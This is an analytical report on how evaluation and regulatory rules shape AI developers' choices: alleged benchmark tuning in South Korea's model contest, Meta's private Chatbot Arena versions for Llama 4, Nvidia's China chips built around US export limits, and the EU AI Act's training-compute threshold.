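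Better evidence would be Motif's scores before and after it used AfterQuery's data, on tests inside and outside the index. If the scores rose only on the index's tests, that would suggest tuning. The ministry was better placed than Artificial Analysis to ask for these scores, since its experts had read the teams' training logs in the first round to check for originality.

Users rated Motif poorly, which fits the allegation but fits other explanations equally well, such as an unpolished interface or weaker Korean. Motif also came last on the NIA tests, which cover Korean, but by too small a margin to prove much.

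Artificial Analysis also had a stake in the answer when the ministry asked it whether its own index had worked. It had built a dedicated platform for the contest, its index supplied a quarter of the score, and the ministry planned to work with it again in the third round. A finding that a team had gamed the index would have embarrassed the company as well as the team. There is no sign that the company favoured anyone, and the team its index helped most was the one that lost.

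### Whether the scoring changed the teams' plans

No public document shows a team changing its plans to gain points. Motif's purchase comes closest, but its motive is disputed. 김 also reported anonymous claims that some teams had worked out where they were losing points on the index and then bought or built similar training data. An employee of one of the surviving teams told 서 that a team could raise even a fairly small model's score by concentrating on a particular benchmark.

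*AAII* (Kim, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Korea third in the world in late August and credited the country's progress partly to the contest's competitive incentives, along with local talent and public investment. If the incentives worked, they may have produced better models, better test results or both, and a higher index score can't show which.

이 argues that the ministry was right to limit the index to 25 points. If the ministry had picked the winners by the index alone, he writes, every team would have worked only on its index score from the next round, and the state would have spent its money on raising scores on a foreign company's leaderboard. He also criticises the ministry for announcing a fixed weight for an index that its operator keeps changing to stop developers from targeting it.

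Artificial Analysis changed its index again on September 4, when version 4.2 doubled the share of private tests, whose questions developers can't see, from 20% to 40%. In an interview with 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, co-founder George Cameron denied that the change had anything to do with Motif. Private tests make it harder for developers to buy data that matches the questions. The change also gives the ministry a new problem if it uses the index again, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the day before the change and rose to second place under the new version.

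### The third round

When the ministry announced the August result, it had not settled the scoring for the third round and said it would consult the three remaining teams. Some of them wanted benchmarks to count for less. That may have been the right change, but all three teams had trailed Motif on the index and would have gained from it. 이 wanted the ministry to keep a large share of the score for usability but measure it by how often a model completes set tasks, a test other evaluators could repeat.

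*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry had planned to choose two finalists by the end of 2026 but now expects to do so in February 2027. Bae, the science minister, had told the cabinet that the government couldn't keep making companies compete for scarce GPUs in this way.

The contest will now focus more on models for particular industries. The government plans a separate project, starting in March 2027, to develop models that can compete with the leading Chinese ones. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, almost nine times the contest's entire budget of 530 billion won, and companies must match that investment. The plan includes 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and, as Nam reported, 800 billion won for training data.

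## Chatbot Arena, private test versions and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare AI models for free. Its main ranking comes entirely from users' votes, whereas users' ratings made up a quarter of the score in South Korea's contest. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its organisers later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

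A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie, or rejecting both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation.

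### How votes become scores

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and sets the strengths so that the predicted results fit the votes as closely as possible:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The published score is the logarithm of this strength, scaled like a chess rating so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Ignoring ties, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the votes against the other model, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Few users would notice a 10-point difference, but it can move a model several places in the ranking where scores are close.

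The leaderboard is meant to include only models that the public can use. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, set this rule in March 2024. A developer can meet it by publishing the model's weights, offering an API, or running the model as a public service. Under the current rules, the Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a public model and then publishes the score, and the developer can't stop the test halfway.

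Developers have much more control over tests of unreleased models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena lists the model under a codename, collects votes until the score settles or the developer withdraws the model, and reports the result to the developer privately. If the developer never releases the model, the score stays private. A developer may test several versions, so it can release the one that scored best without disclosing the others' scores.

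### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with a press release highlighting a score of 1417 on the Arena, which put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the small print, Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). People could download a different version, which ranked 32nd on April 12 after the Arena had tested it too, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

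In a public statement, the Arena blamed Meta, saying that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that the company "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. With "style control", which adjusts scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Style therefore explains some of its success, but fifth is still far above 32nd. Either voters also preferred what it said, or the adjustment missed part of the style's appeal.

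The released model's 32nd place makes it look worse than it was. Many models had almost the same score, and Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which scores the released version on a range of benchmarks, places it a respectable 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, though still below the test version's second place in Chatbot Arena.

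A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The independent researcher Simon Willison complained, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." The Verge judged that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the Arena's rules. But the March 2024 policy limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, and they couldn't use this one, so the Arena should not have listed it.

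Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company and harshly criticised Meta's AI division, but his statement about the different models matches what Meta had already disclosed.

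### Twenty-seven private versions

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried many versions besides the experimental Maverick. They combined records of two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private versions, they collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

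"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, but the Arena did not include the count of 27 in the detailed list it published of what it considered the paper's errors.

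Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. The organisers told them that some competitors were testing many versions privately. They found no private tests by academic laboratories, and concluded that an "unstated policy" favoured a few companies.

The Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test. It said large companies submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism. But in the same reply, the Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer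 could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear and that some developers may not have known they could.

### The best of 27

If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the highest score, testing more versions raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some scores come out too high by chance, and the highest is likely to be one of them.

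Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, and their measured scores vary independently around the same true score in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured score is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true score, so the developer gains about 20 points.

| Versions tested | Average gain from publishing only the best score |
|---|---|
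| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a limit of ten would remove only a quarter of the advantage of testing 27.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a short test. For evenly matched models, and ignoring ties, the standard deviation is roughly

347 / √(number of votes),

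which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The organisers objected that the difference was ordinary statistical noise, since the two margins of error, each about 20 points either way, overlapped. They were right, but a developer that can choose between two scores benefits from such noise. In a second trial, two different versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

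The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. The paper's summary of its simulation puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more versions can't reduce the gain. The Arena pointed out that the result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. For versions of equal quality, the formula above gives about 14 points in the same case, and slightly less once ties count, which is much closer to the Arena's figure than to the paper's.

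Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 27 versions appears 28 points better than average. About half of that lead is luck, and the rest is a real advantage with Arena voters that will persist with further voting. The Arena's team welcomed this kind of selection, writing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps developers to satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

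The calculation also assumes that all 27 versions were candidates for a single release. Meta released two Llama 4 models that month, and if it tested 13 or 14 candidates for each, the gain from luck would be closer to 17 points. The gain would be smaller still if Meta also considered other tests when it chose. Only Meta and the Arena have seen the private scores, so outsiders don't know whether Meta picked the highest-scoring version.

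According to the Arena, the luck "quickly goes to zero" as new users vote on the released model. The speed depends on the number of new votes. If the Arena pools old and new votes, a model whose first 3,000 votes were lucky keeps half of its unearned points after 3,000 new votes and a tenth after 27,000. Launch publicity comes at the start, when the score is most inflated.

### Votes as training data

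Each private version also gives its developer more data, because developers who run their own models see every prompt the Arena sends them and can use those prompts to train the next model. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9%. The Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper's two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two estimates are close when they count the same models.

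Part of the imbalance comes from how often the Arena shows each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while no model from the startup Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. The Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. This policy is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the most new data to the companies that are already ahead.

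To measure the value of Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, using the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. An OpenAI model judged each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
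|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-style prompts but did not improve its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The researchers called this overfitting, meaning that the model had improved at the test rather than overall. But its MMLU score fell only slightly, and MMLU doesn't measure how well a model chats, so some of the gain may be an improvement that users would also notice outside the Arena.

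The Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the Arena. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. That only partly answers the objection, because a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, an example of Goodhart's law. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data raises a model's Arena score, but it doesn't show by how much.

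### Models that disappear

The Arena officially listed 47 of the 243 public models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 to users, often without telling their developers. By their count, it had retired or sidelined 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. They write that this is "far more likely" to happen to open models, which is strong wording for a gap of eight or nine percentage points.

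Removing models from the Arena can distort the ranking because users' questions change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early keeps a score based mostly on English prompts. Its old results also affect the scores of the models it was compared with. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

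The Arena didn't list these counts among the paper's errors. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them.

### What the Arena changed

The Arena responded to Llama 4 mainly by requiring that the model a developer tests match the one it releases. A developer can still get a score shortly before a model's full release, but must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule appears in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30. That version also let developers choose the system prompt (standing instructions) for a public model's test, but the newer policy does not include this permission.

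In its reply to the paper, the Arena had also promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time. On September 18, 2025, it introduced a broader rule, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under this rule, the Arena labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes, but it doesn't specify how many.

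In July 2025 the Arena also began giving more weight to contests between models that appear less often. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties, so gaining 10 points by chance is now less likely to raise a model's rank.

LMArena did not adopt the paper's two most important proposals, which were to publish every private score and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Under the current policy, developers can still test multiple versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. The practice was already common in 2025, when LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside 400 public ones. There is no comparable public count for 2026.

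The changelog does show developers openly submitting successive versions of a model. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Arena added five dated versions of an experimental Amazon chat model to its text leaderboard. The scores are public, so this doesn't create the same bias, but it gives Amazon repeated chances at a high rank.

None of this has hurt the Arena commercially. In September 2025 it began selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 this was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, and it described itself as the neutral third party that the world needs, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Nothing suggests that customers can buy a better rank. But the Arena now earns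 money from companies it ranks, and the developers that test the most would be the least happy with a ban on private scores.

### What the rules encouraged

The evidence is stronger against Meta than against Motif in South Korea, because Motif's reason for buying training data is still in dispute. Meta's own documentation shows that it tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation, submitted it to a ranking based on conversation, and advertised the score alongside a different model. Meta could do this because the Arena listed a model that the public couldn't use.

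Developers more broadly responded to the Arena's rules by submitting extra versions, because the Arena allowed it and kept the unwanted results private. Cohere started doing this only after its researchers learned that competitors did. It then submitted four versions in three months, which the researchers say were for their experiments.

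## Nvidia chips built to fit US export limits

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models. Since 2022 it has made several versions for China that stay just within US export limits, and it has told investors that it sold some of them because they needed no licence. This is the best-documented case of designing a product around a compute limit, though the export limits apply to a chip's speed, not to the amount of compute used to train a model.

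### Two limits in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first set limits for AI chips in October 2022 to keep advanced computing away from China's weapons programmes and surveillance agencies. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip reached two limits at once, and officials would normally refuse the licence.

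The Bureau set one limit, 4,800, on processing performance, which it calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches the limit exactly, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

The other limit was on bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips other than its memory. The Bureau set it at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions together. Bandwidth matters because developers spread a large model over many chips, which constantly share their results.

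Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The table lists published specifications for the server versions and the processing score calculated from them.

| | Processing score | Link bandwidth | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 4,800 | 600 GB/s | Only if the chip reaches both |
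| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

The connection to the host computer adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800, which still leaves both under 600.

A later Nvidia filing supports the processing column. It lists the A800 and H800 among data-centre products that score 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). If both chips exceeded the processing limit, only their bandwidth can have kept them outside the 2022 rule.

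Nvidia (2023) was open about this, telling investors in its report for the quarter to April 2023 that it had sold "alternative products in China not subject to the license requirements", and giving the A800 and H800 as examples. In November 2022 it had also told The Verge that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", as quoted in a news story reposted by the blog technology24foryou (2023). That wording closely follows the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted bandwidth.

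### Why the bandwidth limit went

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth limit. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the Bureau had learned that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the bandwidth limit.

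Cutting the bandwidth between chips by more than half slows training by much less than half, because developers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The new definition of a restricted chip omits the bandwidth parameter, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), lists its removal as a main change. Yet the Bureau told one commenter in the 2023 document that it was keeping the parameter.

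Without the bandwidth limit, the old processing limit of 4,800 was enough to cover the A800 and H800. The Bureau kept that number but defined the score more carefully, as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula has a 2. The Bureau also introduced a new measure:

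performance density = TPP / chip area in mm²

(The area includes only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors.)

The Bureau wrote that it wanted the density limit to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each match one chip at the 4,800 limit, though each is far below it. If each chip has an area of 200 mm², its density is 8, which is high enough to require a licence. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 remained unrestricted at any density, so buyers could still combine those, but they would need more chips and more links between them.

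The table shows how the 2023 rule treated data-centre chips sold to China.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which has 25 days to object |
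| Anything lower | | None under these limits |

Chips for consumers got easier terms. The rule exempted them below 4,800, whatever their density, and required only notification above it.

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new licensing requirements covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders within that time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023). But on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

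### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

Just over a month after the announcement, Nvidia was already working on new chips that would not trigger the restrictions (Fortune, 2023). These included the H20, for data centres, and the RTX 4090D, for gamers.

By its widely published specifications, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 mm². Its scores are therefore

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

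performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 1.3% below 2,400, and its performance density is 9% below 3.2. Reaching either threshold would have required Nvidia to notify the government.

The density limit also meant that only a large chip could come this close. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 mm² to keep its density below 3.2, and that is close to the largest size manufacturers can make in one piece. Nvidia already had a chip that large, the H100, and could sell the same area of silicon with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

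Nvidia reduced the H20's processing speed to fit the export limits, but kept its memory and its links to other chips fast. The links run at 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's, and the memory is larger and faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for running finished models, where speed often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory.

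The RTX 4090D needed a smaller change, a cut of about 11% in arithmetic speed. The original RTX 4090 scores about 5,290 and the 4090D about 4,710, which is 2% below the limit for consumer chips. Nvidia therefore no longer had to notify the US government before exporting the card.

When the export rule tested both arithmetic speed and link bandwidth, Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and cut the bandwidth. Once the rule tested only arithmetic speed, Nvidia cut that and restored the bandwidth. Ordinary demand in China can't easily explain this reversal, because customers there had no reason to want slow links one year and slow arithmetic the next. The reversal is better evidence that the rule shaped the designs than a bunching of chips just under the limit would be, and it doesn't take a large number of chips to show it.

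The new chips did not immediately restore Nvidia's Chinese business. In February 2024, after it had begun shipping alternatives that needed no licence, Nvidia's finance chief said China provided a mid-single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue, down from as much as a quarter, according to Fortune (2024).

### Licences and reversals since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials were again regulating how fast a chip moves data, 18 months after they had dropped an earlier bandwidth limit.

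Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales. The administration then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20's specifications did not change during this period.

Officials have since gone further and approved sales of the H200, which is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100 and has a TPP more than three times the 4,800 limit. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. If a chip far above the limit can get a licence, Nvidia has less reason to design one just below it and more reason to lobby the people who grant licences.

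The 2026 rules are mainly about who uses the chips. On May 31 the Bureau confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. The October 2023 rule included a similar requirement. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months because of an enforcement gap, although Trump officials disputed that the gap had ever existed.

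Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Bureau had known about foreign data centres since at least 2023, when it asked for comments on how to regulate them. On November 16, 2026, it issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

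That rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, which gives data centres three months to stockpile. In 2023 the Bureau had defended short deadlines, arguing that a long delay gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### Obeying the rule or evading it

Nvidia's defenders can argue that it complied with the law rather than evaded it. The Bureau published a limit, and Nvidia built chips that met it and told investors so. The Bureau itself wrote in 2023 that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written", in reply to a commenter who thought good corporate compliance made new controls unnecessary.

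The government also wanted some of these sales. It set up the notification process for chips just below the strictest limits and exempted most consumer chips. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, according to Becher. Earlier that month, she had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would control that chip the next day. A chip designer would struggle to draw clear guidance from the two statements.

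Critics object that the H800 could train large models almost as well as the H100, which the rule was meant to prevent. Fortune described the 800 series as designed "to circumvent" the earlier controls, and the Bureau said in its press release that it was closing loopholes and shutting off "pathways to evade our restrictions".

On the evidence, Nvidia followed the rule openly, so "evasion" is the wrong word for its conduct. But the 2022 rule failed with respect to the H800, mostly because it restricted only chips that exceeded both limits. Nvidia could comply by giving up the feature that mattered less. The 2023 rule did reduce what Chinese developers could buy for training, because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic. It did much less to limit their ability to run models, which the TPP score doesn't measure well.

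### What training runs lack

The Bureau relies on the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises for a chip. Thousands of customers own the chip and can measure its speed themselves, so the kind of under-reporting found among French employers would be easy to detect. Users of an AI model, however, cannot measure its training compute.

The H800 can be compared with the H100, an almost identical chip that Nvidia built when the limit didn't apply. When a developer shortens a training run to stay below 10^25 FLOP, there is usually no larger run to compare it with. The closest substitute would be an internal plan for the larger run, which few companies would publish.

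Nvidia also made these chips only for China, so Chinese customers and US export rules are the obvious reasons for the design. Developers generally sell one model in many countries, so a training compute total just under the EU threshold is weaker evidence that the EU rule influenced the model's design.

As a listed company, Nvidia has to warn investors when a licence requirement could hurt its sales, and its warnings name the products and the rules. A developer that stops a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no similar duty to explain why.

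## How the EU counts training compute against its 10^25 threshold

The EU leaves each AI developer to add up its own training compute. Two honest engineers could reach different totals for the same model, because a modern model often depends on computing that never changes its own parameters, such as running a larger model to write part of the training text. The European Commission enforces this part of the AI Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

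### Duties above the threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That is hard to test, so the Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before a large training run starts. The notice must give this estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

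A developer can use the same notice to contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures don't count as a reason because, in the Commission's view, they manage the risk without removing the model from the class. The duties still apply while officials consider the case.

The European Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25, and its standard for "most advanced" will rise as models improve. A developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and trails the leaders therefore has a reasonable case that the model isn't among the most advanced. Making that case is an alternative to cutting the training run short.

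Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models above the threshold. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source developers who cross the threshold also lose three exemptions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They must then keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

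The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later. The duties of the stricter class then begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. A developer who crosses the threshold without notifying anyone has these duties from the moment of crossing, and risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

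### Where the number came from

EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that training them took about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was a little below the compute used to train the leading models of the day.

The guidelines justify a lower threshold of 10^23 with several pages of calculations, but for 10^25 they say only that training compute is a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities. They don't connect 10^25 to any particular dangerous ability. Negotiators seem to have chosen this round number because it separated the leading models from the rest.

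A fixed threshold becomes worse at singling out the most advanced models as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the largest run of late 2023 is a sixteenth the size of the largest run two years later. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews. The longer the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the more developers will have an unremarkable model close to it, and these developers lose the least by training slightly less to stay below it.

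### The lower threshold and the one-third rule

A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission raised it because its examples below 10^23 were models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. For the final version, it listed eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

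The 10^23 FLOP threshold gives developers only a small incentive to keep a model just under it or to present a broad model as a specialised one. The threshold is only indicative, so a versatile model below it still counts as general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt even at 10^24 FLOP, but labelling a broad model as specialised doesn't make it exempt. Developers would also gain little from avoiding the ordinary duties, which are mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

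Under the guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The draft guidelines set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission switched to a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra text takes more compute.

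If a company modifying a model doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the limit on compute for its changes becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. For example, if the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 on its changes, while one that can't find out or estimate the figure can use only 3.3 × 10^24. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to choose models whose training compute is public.

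A company that exceeds the limit only has to document its own changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the new version is presumed to be one too, and the company must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule can also leave it unclear who has to notify the Commission when two companies' combined training exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company isn't treated as the developer because it added only 31% as much compute as the original training used, and the first developer didn't do the extra training. The guidelines also don't explain how to add up changes by several companies in succession.

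The Commission can close this gap by designating the model, or by holding the second company responsible if it shows that the company's changes significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is only an indicator of such an effect. A developer also can't avoid the count by hiring another company to fine-tune its model, because work done on the developer's behalf counts as its own.

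### What goes into the total

Under the annex to the guidelines, developers should count towards the 10^25 threshold all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the figure used elsewhere in the guidelines covers only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The table lists the main cases and the behaviour each one rewards.

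| Computing | Counts towards 10^25? | Choice it rewards | What limits abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Training less, or moving training to a separate product | Later training by the same developer belongs to the same model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Using a smaller model to write the data, or publishing it | Discarded samples count, so selecting the best is not free |
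| Generating public synthetic data | No | Publishing data, or using other people's | Competitors can use it too |
| Training weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | Training from new weights | The developer has to pay for that training |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No | Building a large teacher and releasing a small student | The teacher has its own total and may have its own duties |
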